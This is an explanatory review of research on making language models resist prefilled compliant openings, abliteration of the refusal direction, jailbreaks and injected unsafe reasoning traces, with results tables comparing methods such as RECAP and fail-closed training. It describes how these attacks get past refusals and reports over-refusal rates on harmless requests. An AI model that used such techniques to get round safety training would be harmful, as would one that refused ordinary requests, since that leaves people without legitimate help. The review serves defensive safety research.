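The prefill comes last, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the prefill can't change the activations or attention weights at any token that the inputs share. A loss that compares these values at the shared tokens therefore starts at zero and gives no training signal. The prefill does affect its own positions and the reply that follows, but the unaltered input has no matching tokens to compare them with.

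A disguise that puts text before the request doesn't have this problem. The shared tokens come after the added text, so their activations change, and training can reverse that change.

The table gives the prefill results as extra compliance, in percentage points. This is the share of harmful requests the model answers when given a prefill, minus the share it answers without one.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
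|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| Activation matching, as in Irpan and colleagues | 50 | 80 |
| Attention matching | 46 | 36 |
| Output matching | 0 | 0 |
| Output and MLP matching | 0 | 0 |

The rise to 80 for Gemma is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because a loss that starts at its minimum should leave a model almost unchanged. The same training lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 59.4% to 50.6%. Some other part of the training must have altered these models, but the paper does not identify it. The argument about token order doesn't depend on these figures.

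### How output matching resists a prefill

For prefills, Gautam and colleagues match only one prediction from the unaltered input, the first token of the reply. Let p₀(· | x) be the original model's probabilities for that token, and let h₁, …, hₖ be the prefill. Training minimises the average, over positions t from 0 to k − 1, of the KL divergence

KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, h₁, …, hₜ))

The model therefore learns to predict, at every point in the prefill, the word it would have started its reply with if there were no prefill. For a harmful request, this is usually the first word of a refusal.

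The loss leaves out the rest of the refusal, which needs no training because a model that has written the first words nearly always completes it. The same tendency to continue an opening makes models with shallow safety alignment vulnerable to harmful openings, but here it helps the model refuse.

The researchers also added a small amount of ordinary training on refusals with a weight of 0.1 to stop the model from settling into compliance. They didn't test output matching without it, so it isn't certain that the improvement comes from consistency alone.

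Training used requests from ClearHarm, each with 23 prefills written by a version of Gemma that doesn't refuse. The test used new requests, in 50 pairs of requests and prefills based on AdvBench. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could be almost 6% even if the measured rate is zero. Extra compliance is also the difference between the compliance rates with and without a prefill, so it would be zero for a model that answered the same requests either way.

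The largest gap is that Gautam and colleagues don't report how the trained models handle harmless requests with a prefill. They report only that Llama's score on the general knowledge test barely changed, from 59.4% to 58.6%. That test doesn't measure whether the model still accepts a legitimate prefill.

Only the decision whether to refuse should stay the same across prefills, because on harmless requests the operator wants the prefill to affect the reply. Suppose the phone company prefills an opening bracket to get replies in JSON. A model that has learned to restart its reply after any prefill might greet the customer instead, and the company's software would fail to read the result. On harmless requests, a developer could instead train the model to match the original model's continuation of the prefill.

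### Decoupled refusal training and backtracking

Decoupled refusal training resembles this form of output matching. It combines safety recovery examples with a second loss that trains the model to predict the start of a refusal at every position in a harmful reply. A 100-token harmful reply then provides about 100 places to learn to switch to refusing, whereas a recovery example provides one. Gautam and colleagues' version differs mainly in using the model's own probabilities for its opening word as the target, instead of a fixed refusal.

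Backtracking adds a special token to the vocabulary. The model learns to write this token and start again when its reply has become harmful, and the software shows the user only the new reply. This makes it natural to abandon a reply mid-sentence, since the discarded part doesn't have to read well. But the method relies on the software around the model, and someone running a downloaded model can forbid the token or display the discarded text.

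Both methods still need harmless examples with partly written replies, as recovery training does.

### Whether training carries over to other weaknesses

If consistency training taught a model to resist misleading context in general, training against one kind of alteration might also help against others. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the results of their main comparison as shares between 0 and 1.

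| Training | Jailbreak success | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Output matching on jailbreaks | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| MLP matching on sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Output matching for calm under rejection | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks seems to have reduced the effect of prefills by about a third, although the model saw no prefills in training. The researchers suggest that both attacks use confident, misleading context, so learning to resist one could help a model resist the other.

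However, the starting value of 0.52 may be wrong. In the paper's detailed prefill results, Llama has 52% and untrained Gemma has 36%. If 0.36 is the right baseline here too, all three kinds of training left Gemma about where it began. Both baselines could be correct, because the main comparison mentions prefills for ClearHarm requests and the detailed results use AdvBench. But a mix-up seems more likely, since 0.52 exactly matches Llama's figure.

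It is also strange that training on jailbreaks would help against prefills when it did almost nothing against jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues found that output matching had almost no effect on jailbreaks across five models, whereas Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues found large effects. The reason is unclear.

The last row of the table is for a model trained to stay calm while a user rejected each of its answers for up to 20 turns. In the main text, the researchers interpret 0.87 as a large rise in harmful compliance and suggest that the model learned to keep engaging when it should have refused. But the appendix lists 0.49 and 0.87 as refusal rates on the same test set, which would make the change a large improvement, and the baseline of 0.49 is consistent with either interpretation.

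The appendix is probably right, because there the researchers compare the 0.87 with a refusal rate of 0.65 after training on ordinary instructions and rates of 0.34 to 0.39 after the three kinds of activation matching, and they interpret all these figures in the same way. Until they correct the discrepancy, the 0.87 is poor evidence that calm training makes a model less safe.

Another test gives better evidence that consistency training can backfire. The researchers gave the calm-trained model biographical facts about one of five notorious people, such as Hitler, to see whether it would adopt that person's outlook. A judge scored its answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more acceptable values. Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The researchers think the model learned to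 be cooperative under pressure and treated the facts at the end as an instruction to play a role.

### Repairing misbehaviour tied to a system prompt

Inoculation prompting can leave a model with bad behaviour that returns when someone restores the system prompt used in training. Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to fix this. They fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen3 models on reckless advice about extreme sports, with a system prompt that described the bad trait. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions without that prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when it was restored.

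The repair treats the system prompt as the alteration:

1. The fine-tuned model answers 200 questions without a system prompt.
2. The researchers put the training prompt before each question and keep the answer as the target.
3. They fine-tune the model on these pairs for one pass.

This reduced misaligned answers under the restored prompt by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead removed only part of the problem, so the improvement didn't come from further training alone. A version that first discarded poor target answers, leaving about 126 pairs, worked about as well.

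The repair also worked on prompts that the training hadn't included. The researchers tried rewordings of the original prompt and descriptions of a character who would behave badly. In the extreme sports case, at most 3% of the repaired model's answers to any of these prompts were misaligned. In similar experiments with bad medical and financial advice, the rate was at most 4% for every prompt except a generic one that openly asked for malice. Some misbehaviour under that prompt is the model following instructions, which the repair did not target.

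The same procedure could help a model that refuses only under one system prompt. The developer would collect the model's refusals under that prompt, then train it to give them under many other system prompts and with no system prompt. This is only a suggestion, because Gautam and colleagues measured general misalignment on eight questions, not refusals of harmful requests.

### Fail-closed alignment

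Some training methods make refusals more robust without using prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) builds on evidence that refusals in many chat models depend on a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction makes the models answer most harmful requests. Coalson and Hong call this "fail-open", after safety systems that let people through when a part breaks, and try to train models that keep refusing when one refusal mechanism fails.

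The training runs in up to ten rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction that controls refusal and add it to those they have already found. They then remove all of these directions from the activations while the model reads harmful requests, and train it to refuse anyway. If the columns of a matrix Q span the directions, with unit length and at right angles, each activation h becomes

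h − QQᵀh

The model has to find a way to refuse that doesn't rely on any of the earlier ones. To keep it useful, the researchers also penalise changes to its answers to harmless requests.

This reduced the average attack success rate across five models to 1.6% against six kinds of jailbreak. It was less effective against prefills containing the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply, where it reduced the average rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. The resulting rate was at most 5.5% for two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B.

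Llama 3 8B was also the model that resisted the jailbreaks best after training, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%, so a developer who tested only on jailbreaks would have rated it the safest of the five. One possible explanation for its weakness against prefills is that every training reply began without one, so the model learned several ways to start a refusal but none to interrupt a harmful reply. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other models had the same limitation and did much better. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on prefills.

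They also compared their method with recovery training and with DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random places in the model and includes prefills in its training. Each cell below gives the average success rate of the six jailbreaks, then the share of harmless XSTest requests answered, both in percent.

| Model | Original | Recovery training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
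| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 / 72 | 2.2 / 30 | 1.9 / 60 | 1.0 / 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 / 98 | 2.2 / 26 | 1.8 / 70 | 0.5 / 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 / 98 | 2.6 / 40 | 2.5 / 34 | 1.1 / 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 / 100 | 39.6 / 100 | 7.4 / 62 | 4.6 / 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 / 94 | 9.0 / 98 | 2.7 / 72 | 1.1 / 96 |

Recovery training made three of the models refuse most harmless requests in this test. It hardly affected Gemma 2 9B in either respect, which is consistent with *Any-Depth Alignment*, where the same kind of training gave this model weak protection against disguised requests.

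The over-refusal comparison favours fail-closed training, because its training data included 200 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest and the test used the other 50. Its high scores therefore partly reflect practice on very similar requests. Coalson and Hong tested prefills only on the original models and their own, so the table can't show which method resists prefills best.

### Training on a pool of openings

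Anyone who can prefill a downloaded model's replies can also edit its weights. One common edit, called abliteration, permanently removes the refusal direction. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to withstand both prefilling and abliteration.

Against abliteration, their method makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that an attacker would remove, so that removing it has less effect on refusals. Against prefills, they use a form of recovery training. At every step, the method draws a new compliant opening for each harmful request from a pool, and trains the model to follow it with the refusal that the original model gave. The full loss is

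λ_d d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

Here d measures how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and d₀ is the value of d before training. R is the loss on ordinary refusals, C is the loss on answers to harmless requests, and P is the loss on refusals after a compliant opening. The λ terms are weights.

Drawing a new opening from a pool each time makes it harder for the model to memorise particular ones. A pool can also cover more ways of starting than the single harmful reply per request that Qi and colleagues used. However, training on short openings may not prepare a model for one that is hundreds of tokens long.

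The harmless examples in C have no prefill, a gap that the recovery training by Qi and colleagues also had.

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their own had the best average composite score. They trained each defence three times. They scored coherence, directness and over-refusal as well as harm, because a broken model that writes gibberish would get full marks on harm alone. But four of the five attacks edited the weights, so the overall ranking mostly reflects resistance to those edits rather than to prefills.

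Despite these methods, models still don't typically resist prefills. According to Gautam and colleagues, a 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues found that all major current open-weight models were consistently vulnerable to them. Removing the prefill feature, as Anthropic has done for several newer Claude models, doesn't protect models that people can download.

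## Training reasoning models to override flawed reasoning

A reasoning model with a prefilled trace continues reasoning that someone else started, and if that reasoning is flawed, it can lead the model to a harmful answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), a method for training models to abandon such reasoning. The researchers, from Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM, first released the work in October 2025.

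### How far borrowed reasoning moves a model

The researchers first measured how much a model's answers depend on reasoning it didn't write. They gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and to Qwen3 4B, then repeated the test with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning as a prefill. The table gives safety scores in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

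| Model | No prefill | Reasoning from the 1.5B model | Reasoning from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | (own) | 51.12 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 (own) |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Reasoning from the 1.5B model, the least safe of the DeepSeek models, lowered the scores of the other four by 21 points on average. Reasoning from the 32B model, the safest, raised the scores of the other four by 20 points. Peng and colleagues describe these changes as a fall of 36.4% and a rise of 91.7%. The percentage rise is much larger mainly because the 1.5B model's score started at only 14.01.

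Qwen3 4B became less safe when given reasoning from the 32B model, which is less safe than Qwen3 4B itself. This reasoning also raised Qwen3 4B's share of helpful answers to harmless XSTest requests from 84.0% to 93.2%. The borrowed reasoning acted much like a system prompt here. If safe answers count as hits and unhelpful ones as false alarms, the smaller model's discriminability (d′) barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.5, while its criterion (c) rose from −0.3 to 0.2.

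The effect extends to mathematics, where reasoning from the 32B model raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on the MATH500 test from 77.8% to 91.2%. This is weaker evidence that models follow reasoning uncritically, because a good opening may contain much of the solution. More generally, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that hints inserted into the trace reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models.

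Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The models they tested usually recovered from disruptions to their reasoning, but less well when the disruption came early. A prefill comes as early as possible, so the two results are compatible. The researchers also found that larger models recovered better, whereas the 32B model in the table lost the most.

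Models also recover from some of their own unsafe reasoning. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) judged the traces and answers of seven DeepSeek-R1 models separately. When the trace was unsafe, the answer was still safe 39% of the time on StrongREJECT and 18% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Prefilling an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered without reasoning, raised the Llama 8B model's safety score on StrongREJECT from 46.6% to 99.7%. These models can evidently refuse, but their reasoning often leads them to comply.

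### Training on good reasoning

Peng and colleagues used two public datasets of examples for training models to reason safely as baselines. To build one of them, SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues had a 70B DeepSeek model write five replies to each of 50,000 requests. They kept only the requests for which a judge rated all five replies safe, which left 40,000 examples. Fine-tuning on these raised the 8B model's safety score on StrongREJECT from 46.6% to 62.3% and left its score on a coding test unchanged at about 40%. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests, which contain no reasoning, raised the safety score to 98.1% but cut the coding score to 17.4%.

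The *STAR-1* dataset is much smaller and has a larger effect on safety. Its reasoning traces are important to that effect, since removing them lowered the safety of three trained models by 18.5 points on average. To reduce over-refusal, its researchers added 915 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Two trained models then answered 78.1% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 68.9%, but their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

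Imitating these traces may also reduce a model's abilities, though the measured difference is small. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that STAR-1 training lowered a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 49.2% to 47.5%, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.7%.

Both datasets select for traces that reason well throughout. A model trained on them gets little practice at continuing from a bad start.

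### How RECAP trains a model to recover

A counter-aligned prefill is a prefilled trace that leans towards the wrong outcome, unsafe for harmful requests and over-cautious for harmless ones. RECAP adds such prefills to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. For each harmful request, a weakly safety-trained 7B DeepSeek model writes five traces, and a safety classifier helps to select an unsafe one.
2. For each harmless request, a version of the same model fine-tuned to be over-cautious writes a trace that leans towards refusing.
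3. The researchers cut each trace to its first 500 words and attach it to half of these requests. The other half have no prefill.
4. The model in training writes 16 continuations for each request, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer.
5. Automated judges score only the final answer, for safety if the request is harmful and for helpfulness if it is harmless.
6. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring continuations more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.

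The 5,000 training requests consist of 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems never have prefills, and the model is rewarded for answering them correctly.

The update uses an existing algorithm called DAPO. If continuation i has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

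For each token, let r be its probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the continuation. Training maximises the average of

min(r Aᵢ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ)

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token in a good continuation has become 28% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain, which prevents very large updates.

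As in recovery training, the average includes only tokens after the prefill.

### Two requests worked through

Peng and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for help building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and a harmless question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Suppose the model writes four continuations for each, with these made-up rewards:

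| Request and prefill | Continuation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, unsafe reasoning | Questions the plan and refuses | 1 | 1.73 |
| Botnet, unsafe reasoning | Follows the plan (three continuations) | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Python, over-cautious reasoning | Drops the refusal and explains the command | 1 | 1.41 |
| Python, over-cautious reasoning | Answers unclearly (two continuations) | 0.5 | 0 each |
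| Python, over-cautious reasoning | Refuses | 0 | −1.41 |

For the botnet request, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the one refusal has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each of the other responses has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. For the Python question, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages, positive or negative. If the model later refuses the botnet request in three continuations out of four, each refusal has an advantage of 0.58 and the one failure has −1.73. If all four continuations earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. DAPO discards groups in which every reward is zero or every reward is high.

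The model therefore has to recover occasionally on its own before training can reinforce recovery. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that recovers 5% of the time would succeed at least once in only 56% of groups of 16 attempts. The researchers mostly used a continuous safety score instead, which also distinguishes a very harmful answer from a slightly less harmful one. When they switched to an all-or-nothing reward, the trained 8B model's safety score on WildJailbreak fell from 88.75% to 82.15%.

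With RECAP, the model has to correct the flawed reasoning itself, whereas safety recovery examples give it a refusal to copy. RECAP also uses prefills with harmless requests, so a model can't earn high rewards by refusing whenever it sees a prefill.

The model could still learn a different shortcut. Every prefill in training recommends the wrong outcome, so the model could also earn high rewards by doing the opposite of whatever the prefill recommends. Its good results without prefills show that it has learned more than this. A direct test would be to prefill good reasoning in response to a harmful request and check that the trained model still refuses.

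### Results against the same training without prefills

The fairest comparison is with DAPO using the same 5,000 requests and rewards but no prefills. The table shows safety scores on harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that got helpful answers, all in percent. The prefills in the second column came from the 1.5B DeepSeek model, not the 7B one used in training.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | With unsafe reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress, harmful | XSTest, harmless | Fortress, harmless |
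|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 60.83 | 90.40 | 90.00 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 68.05 | 60.38 | 46.60 | 65.56 | 90.40 | 84.50 |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 77.00 | 59.42 | 75.50 | 78.49 | 78.40 | 86.00 |
| 8B, no prefills | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 68.86 | 78.00 | 82.80 |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.84 | 91.87 | 91.80 |
| 14B, original | 68.69 | 49.20 | 34.40 | 57.91 | 96.00 | 95.00 |
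| 14B, no prefills | 99.04 | 80.51 | 77.60 | 67.85 | 96.80 | 95.00 |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 98.08 | 91.65 | 80.17 | 96.80 | 97.60 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, without any prefills, raised the 8B model's safety score under unsafe reasoning from 45.05% to 79.23%. With RECAP, the score reached 98.70%, and the number of unsafe answers fell from about 65 to about four. Well over half of the total improvement therefore didn't depend on RECAP. The 14B model followed almost the same pattern.

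The gains on WildJailbreak and Fortress are at least as interesting as gains on tests with prefills, because these two tests used none. Training a model to override flawed reasoning also seems to help when a disguised request caused that reasoning.

On XSTest, the 8B model's helpfulness score was 78.00% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 91.87% after RECAP. Most of this gap reflects damage from the ordinary training, since the original model scored 90.40%. The gap was smaller with the yes-or-no safety reward, where the model scored 89.20% after ordinary training and 95.20% after RECAP. The 14B model scored 96.80% with either kind of training, which left little over-refusal for RECAP to fix.

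RECAP appears to improve a model's judgement, not just its readiness to refuse. Fortress tests both harmful and harmless requests, so its scores can be treated as hit and false-alarm rates. These give d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and c, which measures its overall bias towards refusing or complying. For the 8B model, d′ was 1.4 after ordinary training and 2.5 after RECAP, while c changed only from 0.2 to 0.1. For the 14B model, d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.8 and c stayed at about 0.6.

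Automated judges provided both the rewards and most of the scores. To check the safety scores, three people rated 250 responses. They judged 82.0% of the ordinarily trained model's answers and 92.8% of the RECAP model's answers safe, while GPT-4o judged 82.4% and 93.6% safe. This is good evidence for the safety gain, but the check didn't cover over-refusal.

### Mathematics and the length of answers

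Peng and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests over three training runs. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For AIME, a competition for strong school students, they count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

| Model and training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 81.13 | 91.04 | 71.11 |
| 8B, no prefills | 83.07 | 93.49 | 64.45 |
| 8B, RECAP | 84.33 | 93.50 | 72.22 |
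| 14B, original | 87.33 | 94.76 | 84.44 |
| 14B, no prefills | 89.07 | 97.24 | 85.56 |
| 14B, RECAP | 89.73 | 97.88 | 85.56 |

RECAP clearly didn't harm mathematical ability. The evidence that it helped is weak, because AIME has only 30 problems and the 8B model's advantage is little more than two problems. The researchers don't claim to know what caused the difference.

They also conclude that RECAP keeps the amount of generated text about the same. This holds on most tests, but on StrongREJECT the 14B model's average output rose from 371 to 554 tokens. Most of the increase was in the final answer, perhaps because the model explained its refusals more fully.

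Models trained with RECAP also question their own reasoning more often. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP model's traces included self-questioning, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. In one Fortress example, a request disguised a weapon part with unusual characters. Both models decoded the characters, but the ordinarily trained model kept helping while the RECAP model reconsidered. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that expressions of doubt are central to how reasoning models recover.

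When the model questioned itself on prefilled StrongREJECT requests, 68.9% of the time it first did so after the first quarter of the text it had written itself. Recovery therefore didn't depend on noticing where the prefill ended.

### Share, length and source of the prefills

Peng and colleagues varied the prefills on the 8B model. They used only the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests and prefilled only the harmful ones. The table gives safety scores and helpfulness for different shares of prefilled requests.

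| Harmful requests with a prefill | With unsafe reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress, harmful | XSTest, harmless | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |

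Prefilling every harmful request made the model less helpful than prefilling half of them, but about as safe or slightly safer. Prefilling 75% gave the best results on disguised requests. The researchers chose half as the best compromise.

They attribute the decline after 75% to a lack of practice. If every harmful request comes with a flawed start, the model never has to begin safe reasoning itself. This could explain the lower scores on WildJailbreak and Fortress, although the model trained with all harmful requests prefilled was still safe on 98.72% of plain StrongREJECT requests, the same as the model trained with half of them prefilled. The loss of helpfulness may have a simpler cause, which is that only harmful requests are prefilled, so a larger share gives the model more practice at turning a trace towards refusal and no matching practice at turning one towards help.

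Longer prefills worked better up to a point. Lengthening them from 100 to 500 words raised the safety score on WildJailbreak from 73.85% to 83.71% with little change on XSTest. At 700 words, XSTest helpfulness fell from 91.20% to 86.80%, and the safety results were mixed. The researchers suggest the model came to rely too much on the injected text.

The source of the reasoning mattered most. In a separate comparison, they prefilled harmful requests with either unsafe traces or safe ones from *STAR-1*.

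| Prefill for harmful requests | StrongREJECT | With unsafe reasoning | WildJailbreak | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe reasoning | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Safe prefills did far worse than no prefills because they make the task too easy. The model only has to continue the trace to refuse, so nearly every continuation earns a high reward and the advantages carry almost no information. The same kind of trace helps in supervised fine-tuning because the model learns to produce the reasoning itself, whereas RECAP's loss skips the prefilled tokens.

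This explanation is complete only if most of the harmful requests had prefills. If half had none, as in the main experiment, the requests without prefills should still have provided ordinary safety training, and a score of 33.85% on WildJailbreak would be surprisingly low.

The unsafe traces don't have to come from a related model. Qwen3 4B did about equally well with prefills from a small Llama model and from the DeepSeek model, so a developer could generate one set and reuse it.

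### Replaced and repeatedly reset reasoning

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the whole reasoning trace with a flawed one and closed the reasoning block, so the model had to answer without reasoning further. The 8B model's safety score was 70.29% after ordinary training and 98.08% after RECAP. The 14B model's scores were 73.48% and 96.49%. RECAP had trained the models to recover within their reasoning, but they could also refuse in an answer that contradicted that reasoning.

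In another test, Peng and colleagues let the model recover from flawed reasoning, told it to disregard the discussion and start again, then inserted flawed reasoning once more. After one, two and three insertions, the safety scores were 79.23%, 70.29% and 69.65% for the ordinarily trained model, and 98.72%, 98.08% and 97.44% for the RECAP model. They report that the decline levels off, but it does so only for the ordinarily trained model. The RECAP model failed on two more requests with each further insertion, too few to show a clear trend.

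These tests are adaptive in that the researchers designed them to defeat RECAP's self-questioning. But the tests used a fixed procedure and traces from a weak model, and didn't include a search for reasoning that would fool the trained model in particular. An attacker would probably keep trying different traces until one worked.

Attacks on the request itself were more successful. The 8B model scored between 78.85% and 88.08% on safety after RECAP against five kinds of jailbreak that the training hadn't included, compared with 51.92% to 70.96% after ordinary training.

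### What another team found

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with RECAP, which they rebuilt from its description because the code wasn't yet public. They trained on 3,000 requests, half of them harmful, with yes-or-no rewards. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary reinforcement learning, then for RECAP, in percent.

| Model | WildJailbreak, safe | Fortress, safe | XSTest, helpful |
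|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 70.5 / 74.9 | 66.4 / 69.5 | 95.2 / 94.0 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 87.8 / 93.0 | 74.2 / 81.5 | 91.2 / 94.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8 / 80.2 | 62.7 / 62.5 | 98.5 / 96.2 |

The gains for the two DeepSeek models were much smaller than the original gains, and Qwen3 8B didn't benefit. Unlike the DeepSeek models, Qwen3 8B was safe on 95.2% of StrongREJECT requests before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed, borrowed traces help less as models reason better, because the traces resemble the models' own mistakes less.

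Peng and colleagues' own results complicate this, because RECAP raised Qwen3 4B's WildJailbreak score from 80.72% to about 90% even though that model also started out safe. The yes-or-no rewards may explain part of the disagreement, since they gave weaker results in the original experiments too. Zhang and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competing method carefully.

They then prefilled each model with the first 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning on WildJailbreak. The RECAP models gave safe answers to 19.8%, 45.5% and 40.6% of requests, in the order of the table, compared with 13.0%, 22.0% and 43.4% after ordinary training. These requests are disguised, and the test includes only cases where the model's reasoning had already gone wrong, so the scores should be lower than on StrongREJECT, but the gap from 98.70% is very large. RECAP's best result therefore applies to plain requests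 prefilled with openly unsafe reasoning from a weak model.

RECAP almost always failed when the flawed reasoning hid the harmful purpose by introducing it gradually. After RECAP training, the 7B model answered 2.0% of these requests safely and the 8B model 10.5%, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% after ordinary training.

Both teams trained only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so RECAP's effect on much larger models with more extensive safety training is still unknown.

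The published scores also don't measure whether RECAP teaches models to override over-cautious reasoning on harmless requests. Its training includes such cases, but Peng and colleagues report helpfulness only without prefills, apart from an example in which the trained model overrides over-cautious reasoning and answers the Python question. Configuration-invariant refusal would also require a low refusal rate on harmless requests when the trace is prefilled. The tests don't show whether a RECAP model still makes good use of a helpful prefill, such as the reasoning that raised the 1.5B model's mathematics score by 13 points.

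## Other training methods for edited reasoning traces

RECAP has the model correct flawed reasoning on its own and scores only the final answer. Other methods give the model written corrections to copy, score the reasoning as well as the answer, or train it on only the first few words of the trace.

### The snowball effect

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained only on flawless reasoning can't stop a small mistake from growing, which they call the snowball effect. To look for this effect, they split reasoning traces from a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model and its STAR-1-trained version into steps and had GPT-4o rate each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only traces that began safely and led to a harmful answer. The average rating started below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. When they did the same for harmless requests that were wrongly refused,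 helpfulness ratings often fell from above 4.5 to below 2.

The selection guarantees much of this pattern, because the average has to rise if every trace starts safe and ends in harm. The smooth slope doesn't show that mistakes grow gradually, because traces that turn harmful abruptly at different points also give a smooth curve when averaged.

There is also evidence that whether a model will refuse is usually settled earlier than the text of its trace suggests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations at the first token of the trace in four open reasoning models. It predicted whether the model would finally refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. They also cut traces off after a fifth of their length and sampled eight answers from each, and the eight mostly agreed. When the text of a trace swung between refusing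 and complying, 71% to 92% of the swings had no significant effect on the outcome. A trace can therefore read as safe for several steps when the model is already likely to comply.

### Writing the mistake and the correction

Zhu and colleagues build their training examples from the STAR-1 data. For a harmful request, they start with a safe trace of steps c₁ to cₙ that ends in a refusal. A teacher model inserts a "temptation" after step k, in which the reasoning starts to justify helping, and then a correction that recognises the danger and turns back. The finished trace is

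c₁, …, cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ

For a harmless request, the inserted passage is a "hesitation". For the question about killing a Python process, for example, the trace might contain the start of an explanation of the command, a decision to refuse because the request seems violent, recognition that this is a mistake, and then the rest of the explanation. The data set has 800 temptations and 200 hesitations.

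Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of the whole trace and the answer, including the temptation, so AdvChain teaches the model to write the flawed passage as well as to turn away from it. Recovery training and RECAP use the flawed text only as context and don't train the model to write it. AdvChain may therefore put more harmful material into the traces. Zhu and colleagues don't test a version that omits the flawed tokens from the loss, and they judge safety only by the final answer, so their results don't rule this out.

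The table shows results for the 7B DeepSeek model, in percent. RealSafe-R1 had 15 times as much training data as the other two trained models.

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, disguised requests | Attack success, rewritten traces | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
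| AdvChain | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

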